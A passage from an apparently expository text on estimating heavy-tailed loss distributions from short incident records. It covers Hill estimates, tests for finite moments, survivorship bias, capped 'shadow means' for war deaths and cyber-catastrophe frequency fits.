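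The *Hill estimator* is a simple way to estimate ξ. If losses above u follow a pure power law, the logarithm of X/u follows an exponential distribution with mean ξ, so the average of these logarithms estimates ξ. Hill's method takes the k largest losses and uses the next largest as the threshold:

ξ̂ = (1/k) · [ln(X₁/Xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(Xₖ/Xₖ₊₁)],

where X₁ is the largest loss, X₂ the second largest and so on.

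The operator's five largest losses are 110, 30, 13, 8 and 5 million dollars, and the sixth is 4 million. The logarithms of their ratios to 4 million are 3.31, 2.01, 1.18, 0.69 and 0.22. The average of these logarithms, ξ̂, is about 1.5, and a tail with this index has an infinite mean.

An estimate of ξ from five losses is very imprecise. Ahn and colleagues give the variance of the Hill estimator as about ξ²/k, so the standard error here is 0.66. The rough 95 percent interval is 0.2 to 2.8, which includes tails with a finite variance and tails far too heavy to have a finite mean. The normal approximation behind this interval is poor with so few losses. If the tail above 4 million is exactly a power law, the sum of the logarithms has a gamma distribution, and the exact interval is 0.7 to 4.6.

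A larger k reduces the variance but brings in ordinary losses, which may not follow the same law as the extreme ones. *Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution* reports this problem in an earthquake catalogue. The standard error of ξ was 0.036 when the fit used all 4,985 events and 0.156 when it used only the largest. According to the paper, the smaller figure can badly overstate how well the far tail is known, because the many small events determine the fit. Even within the generalized Pareto family, tail probabilities calculated at the two ends of the 90 percent interval for ξ differed by a factor of 14.

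### How much data the fits need

Assuming that the data come from a particular family of distributions can greatly reduce the number of draws needed to estimate a tail probability p within a given factor. Ahn and colleagues find that this number grows like 1/p with no assumption, but only like ln(1/p) for a normal distribution with a known variance. It grows like the square of ln(1/p) for an exponential distribution, a power law, or a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance.

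The square comes from how errors in ξ affect the estimate. For a power law that starts at a known u, ln(1/p) equals ln(x/u)/ξ. If ξ̂ is too high by a small fraction r, the estimate of ln(1/p) is too low by about the same fraction, so p̂ is too high by a factor of about exp(r · ln(1/p)). To keep p̂ within 10 percent of p, r must be below about 0.1/ln(1/p). The relative error of ξ̂ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so n has to grow in proportion to the square of ln(1/p).

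For p = 10⁻⁶, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the Chernoff bound for counting requires about 1.1 billion draws. Ahn and colleagues' formulas require about 154,000 if the distribution is known to be a power law with a known starting point, and about 18,000 if it is known to be normal with a known variance. For the operator's more modest ε of 0.5 and p = 1/100, the power-law formula requires about 870 incidents, and counting requires about 4,400. At the operator's incident rate, even an analyst who knew that losses followed an exact power law would need over 400 years of records.

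Much of this advantage disappears when the family is only slightly more flexible. Ahn and colleagues took draws from a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.5 and fitted the same family to them, treating ξ and β as unknown. For probabilities down to about one in a million, the fit needed more draws than plain counting to reach the same accuracy. When the true tail was regularly varying but not exactly generalized Pareto, the fit was still more than 10 percent off for a probability of about one in a million after more than a billion draws, at every threshold they tried. They estimate that counting gets within 10 percent with about 480 million draws.

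The comparison depends partly on the fitting method. Ahn and colleagues estimated ξ with a version of the Hill estimator and β from a median-of-means average. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) found that maximum likelihood and probability-weighted moments were more reliable for this distribution than matching ordinary moments, so a different fit might have done better. But Moriyama's theoretical comparison gives a similar result. At levels the sample still reaches, a generalized Pareto fit and a smoothed form of counting become accurate at the same rate. A third method, which uses advance knowledge that the tail is close to a power law, doubles the exponent of that rate. In one of Moriyama's examples, cutting the mean squared relative error to a hundredth takes about 1,000 times as much data with either of the first two methods and about 32 times as much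 with the third, ignoring logarithmic factors.

With twelve incidents, plain counting shows only that the chance of a billion-dollar loss is at most 22 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That bound is too loose to be useful, so the operator has to extrapolate. These comparisons show how much of the apparent precision comes from the assumed family of distributions.

Knowing the mean and variance isn't enough to determine the chance of an extreme event either. Ahn and colleagues estimate the chance of exceeding 16.3 for data with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. A fitted normal distribution gives about 4.2 in a million, while a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the same data gives a chance about 1,000 times higher. The relative variance c² is only 0.02, so the mean would be very easy to estimate. But a mean of 10 and a variance of 2 guarantee only that the chance is at most 4.8 percent.

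### Two fits to the twelve-incident record

The operator can use both a power law and a lognormal distribution to estimate the chance that a loss exceeds 1,000 million dollars. For the power law, 5/12 of the losses exceed 4 million dollars, and with ξ = 1.48 the chance that such a loss also exceeds 1,000 million is (4/1,000)^(1/1.48), or 2.4 percent. Multiplying 5/12 by 2.4 percent gives about 1 in 100. For the lognormal, the logarithms of all twelve losses have a mean of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 1.46. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3.68 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance that a normally distributed value is higher than that is about 1 in 8,600.

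At 2 incidents a year, the power law predicts a billion-dollar loss about once every 50 years and the lognormal about once every 4,300 years. The absence of such a loss from the record hardly helps to choose between them, because the chance of seeing none in twelve incidents is 89 percent under the power law and 99.9 percent under the lognormal. *Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution* reports the same difficulty with far more data, since three different tail formulas fitted one earthquake catalogue almost equally well.

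Each of these chances also assumes that the fitted parameters have no error. For the power law, the exact interval for ξ of 0.7 to 4.6 gives chances between about 1 in 4,900 and 1 in 8. This range does not account for any error in the share of 5/12.

Treating a fitted ξ as exact also makes the tail look too light on average. Johnston shows that if an analyst uses a fitted exponential or power law to set a level that should be exceeded once in 100 draws, later draws exceed it more often. A level based on 50 observations is exceeded 1.22 times in 100 and, by Johnston's formula, one based on five is exceeded about 3.8 times in 100. This happens because underestimating ξ raises the true chance of exceeding the level by more than overestimating ξ lowers it.

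Johnston's remedy is to average over the possible values of ξ instead of choosing one. Starting from a standard prior that weights each value by 1/ξ, the chance that a loss above u also exceeds x becomes

(1 + ln(x/u)/S)^(−k),

where S is the sum of the k logarithms, 7.42 for the operator. Levels set in this way are exceeded exactly as often as intended, on average over repeated samples, whatever the true ξ. The corresponding calculation for a lognormal replaces the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails.

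| Loss above | Power law, fitted ξ | Power law, averaged over ξ | Lognormal, fitted | Lognormal, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110 million | 1 in 22 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 67 | 1 in 33 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 39 | 1 in 8,600 | 1 in 430 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 470 | 1 in 88 | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 5,400 |

Just beyond the data, the two families roughly agree. At a billion dollars, their fitted chances differ by a factor of almost 90, which averaging over the parameters reduces to about 11. The averaged figures are better suited to a decision, but they aren't guaranteed to be within a given factor of the truth. Like the 1/13 chance of exceeding the largest loss, they are correct on average over many records but may be far off for any single record.

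The choice of family also affects expected harm. Under the fitted power law, losses above a billion dollars add at least 20 million dollars a year, two thirds of the operator's naive estimate for all its losses. Under the fitted lognormal, they add at least about 0.2 million dollars a year.

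## Checking the tail condition with few incidents

Any upper limit on the mean severity needs an assumption about the tail, namely that very large losses are rare or impossible. The operator can use its own record to refute this assumption, but not to confirm it.

The operator's twelve losses were all below 200 million dollars, and one was 110 million. That loss refutes the assumption that no incident can cost more than 100 million. The record doesn't confirm a cap of 200 million, though, because even if one incident in a thousand cost 200 billion, about 99 percent of twelve-incident records would contain no such loss.

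### Why no general test exists

The Bahadur–Savage argument also rules out a general test that the mean severity is below a given value, such as 50 million dollars. The test would start from the hypothesis that the mean is at least 50 million and wrongly reject it at most 5 percent of the time. If a hazard has a mean of 15 million, adding a 1 in 10,000 chance of a 350 billion dollar loss raises the mean to about 50 million, but 99.9 percent of twelve-incident records contain no such loss. The test can therefore reject the hypothesis for hardly more than 5 percent of records from the original hazard, which is hardly better than rejecting at random.

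The operator can use data to show a lower limit on how bad its hazard is, such as the 4.2 million dollars from Zhu and Duchi's method, but it can never show an upper limit.

It can be hard to tell from samples whether a distribution's mean is even finite. Cutting off an infinite-mean distribution at a high enough level makes its mean finite, and mixing a tiny share of an infinite-mean distribution into a mild one makes the mean infinite, but both changes barely affect the samples. In *Can the finiteness of a mean be tested?*, Hawkins (1997) proves that no test that is certain to stop eventually can tell finite from infinite means with arbitrarily high probability, even if the analyst decides after each observation whether to collect more data.

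Some statisticians think the question is a mistake. *Evan Warfel asks a question* (2021), a statistics blog post, includes the argument that every measured quantity has a bound, such as the total money supply for dollars, and so has a finite variance. But a very large bound on losses barely restricts the mean or c².

### What the published tests assume

Statisticians have nevertheless published tests for finite moments, which exclude the problematic distributions by assumption. *Testing for (In)Finite Moments* (Trapani, 2016) assumes a regularly varying tail, so that the losses in the sample carry information about larger losses not yet observed. The null hypothesis is that a given moment is infinite, and rejecting it is evidence that the moment is finite.

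To check whether the variance is finite, the analyst calculates c² from the sample, raises e to the power (2/π)(1 + c²) and takes the square root. The analyst multiplies the result by each of a set of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, then finds the share of products below 1 and the share below −1. If the variance is infinite, c² grows without limit as the sample grows. The multiplier becomes so large that nearly all the products lie far from zero, about half on each side, and both shares approach one half. If the variance is finite, the multiplier approaches a finite limit and the shares stay away from one half.

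The operator's c² of 3.9 gives a multiplier of about 4.8. Trapani's simulations get the best results with n^(4/5) random numbers, or about seven for twelve incidents. With these settings, the test would reject infinite variance in about 3 percent of runs on the operator's record. Even if all twelve losses had been equal, the most reassuring record possible, it would reject in only about one run in five. Because the outcome depends on the random numbers, two analysts with the same twelve losses can reach different conclusions.

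Trapani's simulations, which start at 100 observations, test whether the fourth moment is finite. When it is, the test detects this more than half the time once there are about 500 observations. A simpler test using the Hill estimator needs about 10,000 for one of the two kinds of data. Trapani warns that testing for infinity with a finite sample is "bound to be conceptually unclear", and describes the test's purpose as deciding whether a moment is small enough to treat as finite.

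Failing to reject a hypothesis tells an analyst little, and tests differ in which hypothesis they start from. *Measuring productivity dispersion* (2019) applies Trapani's test to firms' labor productivity and fails to reject an infinite variance in almost all of its country-year samples. *A note on the bootstrap method* (Fedotenkov, 2014) discusses a test that starts from the opposite hypothesis, that the moment is finite, and compares the average of the full sample with averages of smaller ones. With twelve incidents, an operator could easily fail to reject either hypothesis, and could then correctly report "no evidence of a finite variance" or "no evidence of an infinite variance", depending on the test.

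Olivero and Talay (2022), in *A hypothesis test for the domain of attraction of a random variable*, call the detection of an infinite mean ill-posed as it stands. They restrict it to variables whose rescaled sums approach a normal distribution or a heavy-tailed stable distribution. To test whether a loss has a finite mean, they take the square root of each observed loss, since the mean is finite exactly when the square root has a finite variance. They split the square roots into consecutive blocks and add up each block's deviations from the overall average. They then multiply the absolute sums of neighbouring blocks, add up the products and divide by the sum of the squared block sums. The ratio is close to 2/π, or 0.64, when no block dominates, and close to zero when a few huge values dominate.

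A ratio far from 0.64 is evidence of an infinite mean. But even inside the restricted class, a ratio near 0.64 doesn't show that the mean is finite, because some variables with an infinite variance also have sums that approach a normal distribution.

Other tests assume that the data come from a particular family of distributions. *Modified Greenwood statistic and its application for statistical testing* (2024) tests for infinite variance among generalized Pareto or Student's t distributions, where a single parameter determines whether the variance is finite. The mixing argument fails inside such a family, because a mixture of a mild distribution and a rare enormous loss doesn't belong to it.

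In *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate*, Aliakbarpour, Biswas and colleagues (2020) assume less about the shape and give a finite-sample guarantee. The *hazard rate* at x is the density at x divided by the probability of exceeding x. It is constant for an exponential distribution. They call a distribution light-tailed if its hazard rate never falls, and heavy-tailed if its hazard rate falls at least as steeply as a stated slope over a range holding at least a stated share of the probability. They also require the density to be smooth and never increase, because otherwise two distributions could differ on intervals too small for the sample to hit.

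The method of Aliakbarpour and colleagues sorts the observations, cuts them into groups of equal size and measures how fast the groups widen. If the operator cuts its record after the third, sixth and ninth losses, the first three groups end at 1, 3 and 8 million dollars, so the widths are 1, 2 and 5 million. For an exponential distribution, the widths would be in the ratio 1 to 1.4 to 2.4. The operator's groups widen faster, as they would with a heavy tail, but each contains only three losses. The experiments in the paper used about 51 million and 300 million points to separate a half-normal distribution from a heavy-tailed one. The method also skips the last groups, which contain the rarest losses. In addition, a tail can be heavier than exponential and still have a finite mean and variance.

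### Five checks on a short record

Analysts with few incidents usually rely on simpler checks. The quickest is to compute the largest loss's share of the total, which is 61 percent for the operator. If severities followed an exponential distribution, the largest of twelve losses would average about 26 percent of the total. It would reach 61 percent or more in only about one record in 2,700. The operator's twelve incidents are therefore enough to reject an exponential tail.

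A small share would not have been reassuring, because the two-point hazard usually produces twenty equal losses, which give a share of 5 percent even though a loss 100,000 times larger is possible. As the record grows, the share should shrink towards zero if the mean is finite, but it can shrink very slowly. For a power law with ξ = 0.8, it shrinks roughly like n^(−0.2), so going from 100 to 1,000 incidents reduces it by little more than a third.

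Olivero and Talay (2025), in *A novel methodology to test infinite expectations*, examine a related check, the ratio of the largest value to the number of observations. In theory, this ratio goes to zero if the mean is finite and keeps returning to ever higher values if the mean is infinite. But it jumps only when an observation sets a new record, and a sequence that grows from 12 to 1,000 observations sets only about four new records on average. Between records the ratio falls steadily, so most of the time a hazard with an infinite mean looks as if its mean were finite.

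Recomputing the mean without the largest loss gives 6.4 million dollars instead of 15 million. This adds no new information, since the ratio of the two means follows from the largest loss's share of the total and the number of incidents. But it is a useful warning, because a fall of more than half shows a manager how much the estimate depends on one event. The comparison measures only how sensitive the estimate is to losses that happened. If there were twenty equal losses, dropping one would leave the mean unchanged, even if a much larger loss were possible.

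The *mean-excess plot* shows, for each threshold u, the average amount by which losses above u exceed it. The curve is flat for an exponential tail and rises for a heavier one. For a generalized Pareto tail with ξ below 1, it is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), and a slope of 1 or more means the variance is infinite.

| Threshold ($ million) | Losses above it | Mean excess ($ million) | Mean excess without the largest loss ($ million) |
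|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 15 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 29 | 10 |
| 8 | 3 | 43 | 13.5 |
| 13 | 2 | 57 | 17 |

Between 0 and 8 million the operator's curve has a slope of 3.5, which corresponds to a ξ of 0.78 and an infinite variance. Without the largest loss the slope is 0.9 and ξ is 0.47, which would make the variance finite. The plot can never reveal an infinite mean. If the mean is infinite, the true mean excess is infinite at every threshold, but the average of a few losses is always finite, so any slope read off the plot converts to a ξ below 1.

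The *Hill plot* doesn't have this limitation. The analyst calculates the Hill estimate of ξ from the top k losses for every k and looks for a range where it stays level. The operator's estimates stay between 1.3 and 1.7 for every k from 1 to 8. Their agreement isn't independent evidence for the value of about 1.5 from the top five, because each estimate reuses most of the losses behind the previous one. The standard error, about ξ/√k, is still 0.5 at k = 8.

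A level stretch can also appear without a power law. If the operator's losses followed the lognormal from the previous section, the true ξ would be zero, but Hill estimates would average about 1.2 from losses above 4 million dollars and about 0.5 from losses above 110 million. Other estimators share this weakness. Olivero and Talay tested one on a finite-variance variable with a ξ of 0.45. The estimates averaged 0.56 with 100,000 draws and 0.54 with a billion. Every billion-draw sample gave an estimate of at least 0.53, which would have led an analyst to conclude that the variance was infinite.

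Even a long record requires a choice of threshold. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system*, studied power failures at an American utility and measured each event by the number of lines that went out. A power law fitted best above 20 outages, and almost as well above 16, but they chose a threshold of 10 to keep more events, partly so they could compare causes and seasons. This gave them 558 events in six years and a ξ of about 0.77, with a standard error of about 4 percent.

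The fifth check compares the *likelihoods* of two fitted curves, meaning how probable each makes the observed losses. For the operator's five losses above 4 million dollars, the lognormal from the previous section makes the sizes about 8 percent more probable than the power law does. That is practically no evidence for choosing between the curves, but they differ by a factor of almost 90 in the chance of a billion-dollar loss.

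The next table shows how the checks improve with more data. At 2 incidents a year, the operator would need 50 years to reach the second column and 500 to reach the third. The two Hill rows assume a true ξ of 1, and the second uses the top n^(3/4)/ln n losses, the number that worked best in Trapani's simulations.

| Check | 12 incidents | 100 incidents | 1,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the largest loss, exponential tail | 26% | 5% | 0.7% |
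| Relative error of the mean excess over the top quarter, exponential tail | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Standard error of ξ, losses above $4 million | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Standard error of ξ, Trapani's number of top losses | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Typical likelihood ratio for the lognormal over the best power law, if the lognormal is true | 1.4 | 18 | over a trillion |

With twelve incidents, the operator can reject an exponential tail but can conclude little else. With 100, it could distinguish a ξ of 0.5 from a ξ of 1 if the power law really began at 4 million dollars, but the likelihood comparison could still favour the wrong curve. With 1,000, the comparison would be decisive over the range of observed losses, but it would not rule out a tail that follows the lognormal up to the largest loss and a power law after that.

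### The hidden-class check

Since no plot can show what the record lacks, an assessor can ask what would have to be missing for the estimate to be badly wrong. Suppose one incident in 20 belongs to a class that costs 300 million dollars per incident. That class adds 0.05 × 300 million, or 15 million dollars, to the mean severity, which roughly doubles it. The chance that twelve incidents include none of that class is 0.95¹², or 54 percent, so the record would more likely than not contain no sign that the true mean is about twice the estimate.

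Rarer classes are easier to miss but have to be more expensive to matter as much.

| Chance per incident | Absent from 12 incidents | Absent from 100 | Absent from 1,000 | Loss that adds $15 million to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 54% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | $300 million |
| 1 in 100 | 89% | 37% | under 0.1% | $1.5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | $15 billion |

The assessor then asks whether any known mechanism could produce such a loss. For example, each of the operator's twelve incidents may have affected a single customer, but the operator sends software updates to thirty customers at once. A faulty update that cost each of them $10 million would cause a $300 million loss. The assessor can now ask whether one incident in 20 could be of this kind, which at 2 incidents a year means one every ten years. If the operator updates one customer at a time and stops at the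 first failure, this mechanism disappears. Failing to find any mechanism is weaker evidence, because people seldom think of a kind of failure they have never seen.

Real records contain such classes. Weather caused only 29 of Ahmad and Dobson's 558 large power failures, about 1 in 19, so a random record of twelve failures would have included no weather events 53 percent of the time. Yet weather events had by far the heaviest tail, with a ξ of about 2.0, compared with 1.0 for events caused by trees and 0.4 for the rest. A fit to a record without weather events would have missed this tail.

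The effect can be much larger when severity is in dollars. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 incidents from decentralized finance, financial services run by programs on blockchains. They class ten as systemic failures, such as the collapse of the Terra currency, with combined losses of 61.8 billion dollars. The other 695 cost 17 billion. The mean loss is about 112 million dollars with the ten and 24 million without them, but a random sample of twelve incidents would include none of the ten 84 percent of the time. Elem and Talmon leave the ten out of their main analysis because the emergency controls they study could not have prevented them, but an investor estimating total losses would have to include them.

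### Incidents that left no record

A record can also be incomplete because some incidents went unrecorded. Small incidents are the most likely to be missed, but missing them has little effect on expected harm. If the operator logged only half of its losses below 3 million dollars, there were 17 incidents in six years instead of 12. Including the missing incidents raises the rate from 2 to 2.8 a year and lowers the mean severity from 15 to 11 million. These changes nearly cancel, so expected harm rises only from 30 to about 31 million a year.

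Missing small losses can still distort an estimate of the far tail if the analyst fits one curve to all the data. Adding the five unreported losses, each of 1 or 2 million dollars, lowers the fitted lognormal's estimate of the chance that an incident costs more than a billion dollars from 1 in 8,600 to about 1 in 86,000. The Hill estimate from the losses above 4 million dollars doesn't change, which is a good reason to fit the tail separately.

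Large incidents are missing from the data when they destroy whoever would have recorded them. Suppose that companies like the operator have a 30 percent chance of a ruinous accident within six years, and that nine out of ten such accidents close the company. Out of 100 companies, 70 have no accident and 3 survive one. An analyst who collects the 73 survivors' records finds that 4 percent of these companies had an accident, about a seventh of the true frequency. If the accident always closed the company, the survivors' records would contain none, however common it was.

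*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies this reasoning to catastrophes that could end humanity. People can study the past only if no earlier catastrophe prevented them from existing, so the historical record tends to understate how often such catastrophes happen, most of all for the deadliest.

How much an analyst can learn from survival depends on how they came across the case. If an insurer chose a company six years ago and it is still trading, that is some evidence that ruinous accidents are rare. It would be no evidence if the analyst only ever saw companies that were still trading, because any company ruined by an accident would be missing from the sample. The analyst can avoid this problem by starting from a list of all the companies that existed at the beginning of the period, including those that later closed. For asteroid impacts, the Moon's craters provide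 a record that doesn't depend on anyone on Earth having survived, but many other hazards have no such outside record.

### Misreading a goodness-of-fit test

Analysts often support a choice of curve with a *goodness-of-fit test*. One such test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap D between the observed share of losses at or below each size and the share that the fitted curve predicts. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if the losses came from the curve. A small p-value is therefore evidence against the curve, though it is easy to mistake it for evidence in the curve's favor.

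Elem and Talmon report a D of 0.150 and a p-value below 0.001 for the losses that emergency controls could have addressed, and take this to confirm that the losses follow a power law. They don't state the hypothesis, threshold or number of losses for the test. If the null hypothesis was the usual one, that the losses follow a power law, the result rejects it. The standard approximation for the p-value is 2 exp(−2nD²), which falls below 0.001 for a D of 0.150 once n reaches about 170. With all 601 losses in their category, the p-value would be far smaller.

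They may instead have tested some other curve, such as an exponential. A small p-value would then be evidence against that curve, but it would not show that a power law was right. The p-value does not confirm the power law under either reading.

The exponent of 1.33 is ambiguous too. If it describes the chance of exceeding a given loss, as α does in Chen and Wang's figures, then ξ is 0.75 and the mean is finite. If it describes the density, as in some software, the exponent for exceeding a loss is 0.33, so ξ is about 3 and the mean is infinite. Elem and Talmon report that fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80 percent of these losses. A power law with ξ = 0.75 over the whole range would put only about 54 percent of the total in the top 50 of 601 incidents. With ξ = 3, one or two losses would typically make up most of the total. Neither version fits well over the whole range, which is consistent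 with reading the p-value as a rejection. A power law could still hold above some higher threshold.

Their practical conclusion still holds. Emergency controls are most valuable against a few enormous thefts if those thefts cause most of the losses, and we can see that they do by counting incidents, without fitting a curve.

A large p-value doesn't confirm a fitted curve either. The largest gap between the operator's twelve losses and its fitted lognormal is also 0.150, but with so few losses the standard calculation gives a p-value of about 0.93, whereas a gap of that size is enough to reject a curve with 601 losses. The 0.93 is also too high, because the calculation assumes the analyst chose the curve without looking at the data, and a curve fitted to the losses usually lies closer to them than the true one would. An analyst can correct for this by simulating many records from the fitted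 curve, refitting the curve to each and counting how often the gap exceeds 0.150. After such a correction, the operator's lognormal still passes comfortably, and so does the power law fitted to its five largest losses.

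## Evidence from outside the incident record

Twelve incidents can't show that enormous losses are impossible or very rare, so the operator needs some other reason to believe it. The operator may know a physical limit on the harm, have access to records of many smaller incidents of the same kind, or understand how the harm comes about well enough to calculate its probability. If none of these is available, it can ask experts for their judgment.

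### A cap on the harm

The power law fitted to the operator's five largest losses, with a ξ of about 1.48, has an infinite mean. A cap B on the loss, such as the value of the property at risk, makes the mean finite by ending the area under the curve P(X > x) at B. If we count every loss that would have exceeded B as a loss of exactly B, the losses above a threshold u average

u + u · [(B/u)^(1 − 1/ξ) − 1]/(1 − 1/ξ).

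With u = 4 million dollars and a cap of 10 billion, this is about 149 million. Five of the operator's twelve losses are above 4 million, and the other seven add 1.2 million to the average over all twelve. The mean severity is therefore (5/12 × 149 million) + 1.2 million, or about 63 million dollars, which is more than four times the sample mean of 15 million.

| Cap | Mean severity, fitted ξ of 1.48 | Mean severity, ξ from 0.7 to 4.6 |
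|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $16 million | $6 million to $46 million |
| $1 billion | $29 million | $7 million to $160 million |
| $10 billion | $63 million | $7 million to $960 million |
| $100 billion | $137 million | $7 million to $5.8 billion |

Above 1 billion dollars, raising the cap tenfold only roughly doubles the fitted mean, so a rough estimate of the cap is enough. The operator's uncertainty about ξ matters much more. With a cap of 10 billion dollars, the two ends of the exact 95 percent interval for ξ give means that differ by a factor of about 140 (last column).

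The calculation also assumes that one power law holds from 4 million dollars to the cap, although the operator has seen nothing above 110 million. Without that assumption, the operator would need tens of thousands of incidents even with a cap of 10 billion. The cap also has to apply to the harm being estimated. A contract that limits the operator's liability to 200 million dollars per incident doesn't limit its customers' losses, which could be far larger.

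### War deaths and the shadow mean

War death tolls have a heavy tail, but they cannot exceed the world population. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected data on 565 armed conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They scaled each death toll to the 2015 world population of about 7.2 billion and estimated a ξ of about 1.6 for the tail. Taken literally, this implies an infinite mean. Cirillo, who also wrote the section on wars in *Forecasting* (2020), calls the infinite mean only apparent because of the population limit.

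To combine the heavy tail with the cap, Cirillo and Taleb transform the data before fitting a curve. With L as the lowest death toll they consider and H as the cap, a toll of y becomes

φ(y) = L − H · ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

The transformation hardly changes a toll far below the cap H. The Three Kingdoms wars in third-century China, the deadliest conflict in the data relative to population, killed about 19 percent of the people then alive. That corresponds to 1.35 billion deaths today, which the transformation raises only to 1.5 billion. As a toll y approaches H, however, φ(y) grows without limit. The transformed tolls therefore have no cap, and a generalized Pareto distribution can describe their tail. Reversing the transformation brings every value of the fitted distribution back below H.

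The mean of the resulting distribution is the *shadow mean*. For conflicts above L it equals

L + (H − L) · e^c · c^(1/ξ) · Γ(1 − 1/ξ, c), with c = β/(ξH),

where β is the scale of the fitted distribution and Γ(a, c) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(a−1)e^(−t) from c to infinity.

For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths in today's terms, Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 36.9 million deaths, about twice the sample mean of 17.7 million. Putting their published ξ and β into the formula gives a lower figure, about 31 million. At the other thresholds they tried, the shadow mean was between 1.85 and 2.9 times the sample mean. The same method, applied to the operator's fitted power law with caps of 1, 10 and 100 billion dollars, gives mean severities of about 25, 56 and 122 million dollars. These are slightly below the values in the table because the transformation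 spreads the largest losses below the cap instead of placing them all at it.

Raising the cap on war deaths from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the shadow mean by less than 10 percent. Lowering the cap can have a larger effect. If no war could be worse than the Three Kingdoms wars, the cap would be 1.35 billion and the shadow mean would be about 16 million deaths, slightly less than the sample mean. The shadow mean's excess over the sample mean therefore depends on wars deadlier than any on record. Cirillo and Taleb consider such wars possible because modern weapons and connections could spread a conflict to the whole world, but this is a judgment about technology that data on past deaths can't confirm.

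The data are also rough. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 to 36 million deaths. Cirillo and Taleb drew each toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates and found that ξ barely changed. It fell to 1 or below in fewer than 0.5 percent of the samples they drew with replacement from the data. These checks suggest that errors in the recorded tolls have little effect on ξ, but they don't test how the tail behaves beyond the largest recorded toll.

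*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses a shorter and more consistent record, the battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A power law is a good fit for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Its density has exponent 1.53, so the chance of exceeding x falls like x^(−0.53), and ξ is about 1.9. Clauset applies no cap because he is asking whether large wars have become less common since the Second World War.

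To answer it, he kept the starting years of the 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the recorded sizes. He counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths. Only five such wars began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years between 1823 and 1939. Yet 62 percent of his simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, even though the risk in them never changed. Since the sizes came from the record, no simulated war was deadlier than the Second World War. The simulation can therefore test whether the pattern of wars changed, but it can't estimate their mean severity.

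Cirillo and Taleb also find no evidence of a decline. In their data, without scaling for population, conflicts with more than 5 million deaths began on average 93 years apart. At a constant rate, the chance of sixty years without one would be about 52 percent.

Neither result shows that the risk has stayed the same. Clauset points out that his test has little power because there have been so few large wars, and he calculates that the postwar pattern would have to last about 100 more years to be statistically distinguishable from chance. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), Fagan, Knight and colleagues searched for changes in the distribution without choosing dates in advance, and found changes around 1910 and 1950, among others.

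Part of the disagreement is about whether to divide deaths by world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds little support for a decline in the raw numbers of battle deaths, but finds one after adjusting for population. Clauset objects that this adjustment assumes a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled. There is still good reason to adjust when estimating the average person's risk of dying in a war. If wars did become milder around 1950, a shadow mean based on two thousand years of conflicts overstates the present danger.

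### Smaller incidents of the same kind

Small incidents are much more common than large ones, so including them can make a record far longer. Suppose ten companies like the operator share their records, and 50 of the combined 120 losses are above 4 million dollars, again with a ξ of 1.48. The standard error of ξ falls from 0.66 to 0.21. With a cap of 10 billion dollars, the range for the mean severity narrows to about 20 million to 140 million dollars. The narrower range is valid only if the losses of all ten companies follow one distribution and the small losses follow the same curve as the large ones.

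Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, apply this idea to cyber insurance. An existing catalogue of cyber catastrophes contained only 24 events in 30 years, too few to test a power law. They therefore used a language model to identify insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that arose from the same event. They found more than 150 events with at least two victims and losses below $1 billion, which they call "kittens". They added the four catastrophes from those years, including the 2023 theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit and the 2024 outage caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update.

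Insurance claims don't measure the full economic loss, because a policy pays nothing below its deductible or above its limit. Henderson and colleagues therefore measured each event by its number of victims, giving more weight to claims from years with fewer claims. All four catastrophes were among the ten largest events by this measure, though one ranked only seventh.

They then fitted a power law and tested the fit with simulated samples. The p-value was 0.524, so they had no reason to reject the power law. A lognormal distribution and a power law with an exponential cutoff both fitted slightly better on average, but not significantly. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. Its exponent of 1.74 again describes the density, so ξ is about 1.35 and the mean is infinite without a cap. An event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer.

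From 10,000 fits to resampled data, they estimate that an event 100 times the size of MOVEit would happen once every 206 years on average, and they put its cost at about 200 billion dollars. The return period has a standard deviation of 621 years across the fits. Averaging return periods that vary this much makes the event look too rare. If half the fits gave 50 years and half gave 362, the average would also be 206 years, but the average yearly chance would correspond to one event every 88 years. An insurer that wants to know its expected losses should average the yearly chances.

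The older catalogue partly tests the fit, which predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit about every 28 years. If MOVEit cost 1 billion dollars, the catalogue contains nine events at least ten times as costly in the last 28 years. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the losses in the catalogue date from 1998 to 2004, and that only one event since 2005 was ten times as costly as the CrowdStrike outage, for which they use a loss of 1.7 billion dollars. This makes the prediction more plausible for recent years, but only if the distribution was different in the earlier years, in which case it could change again.

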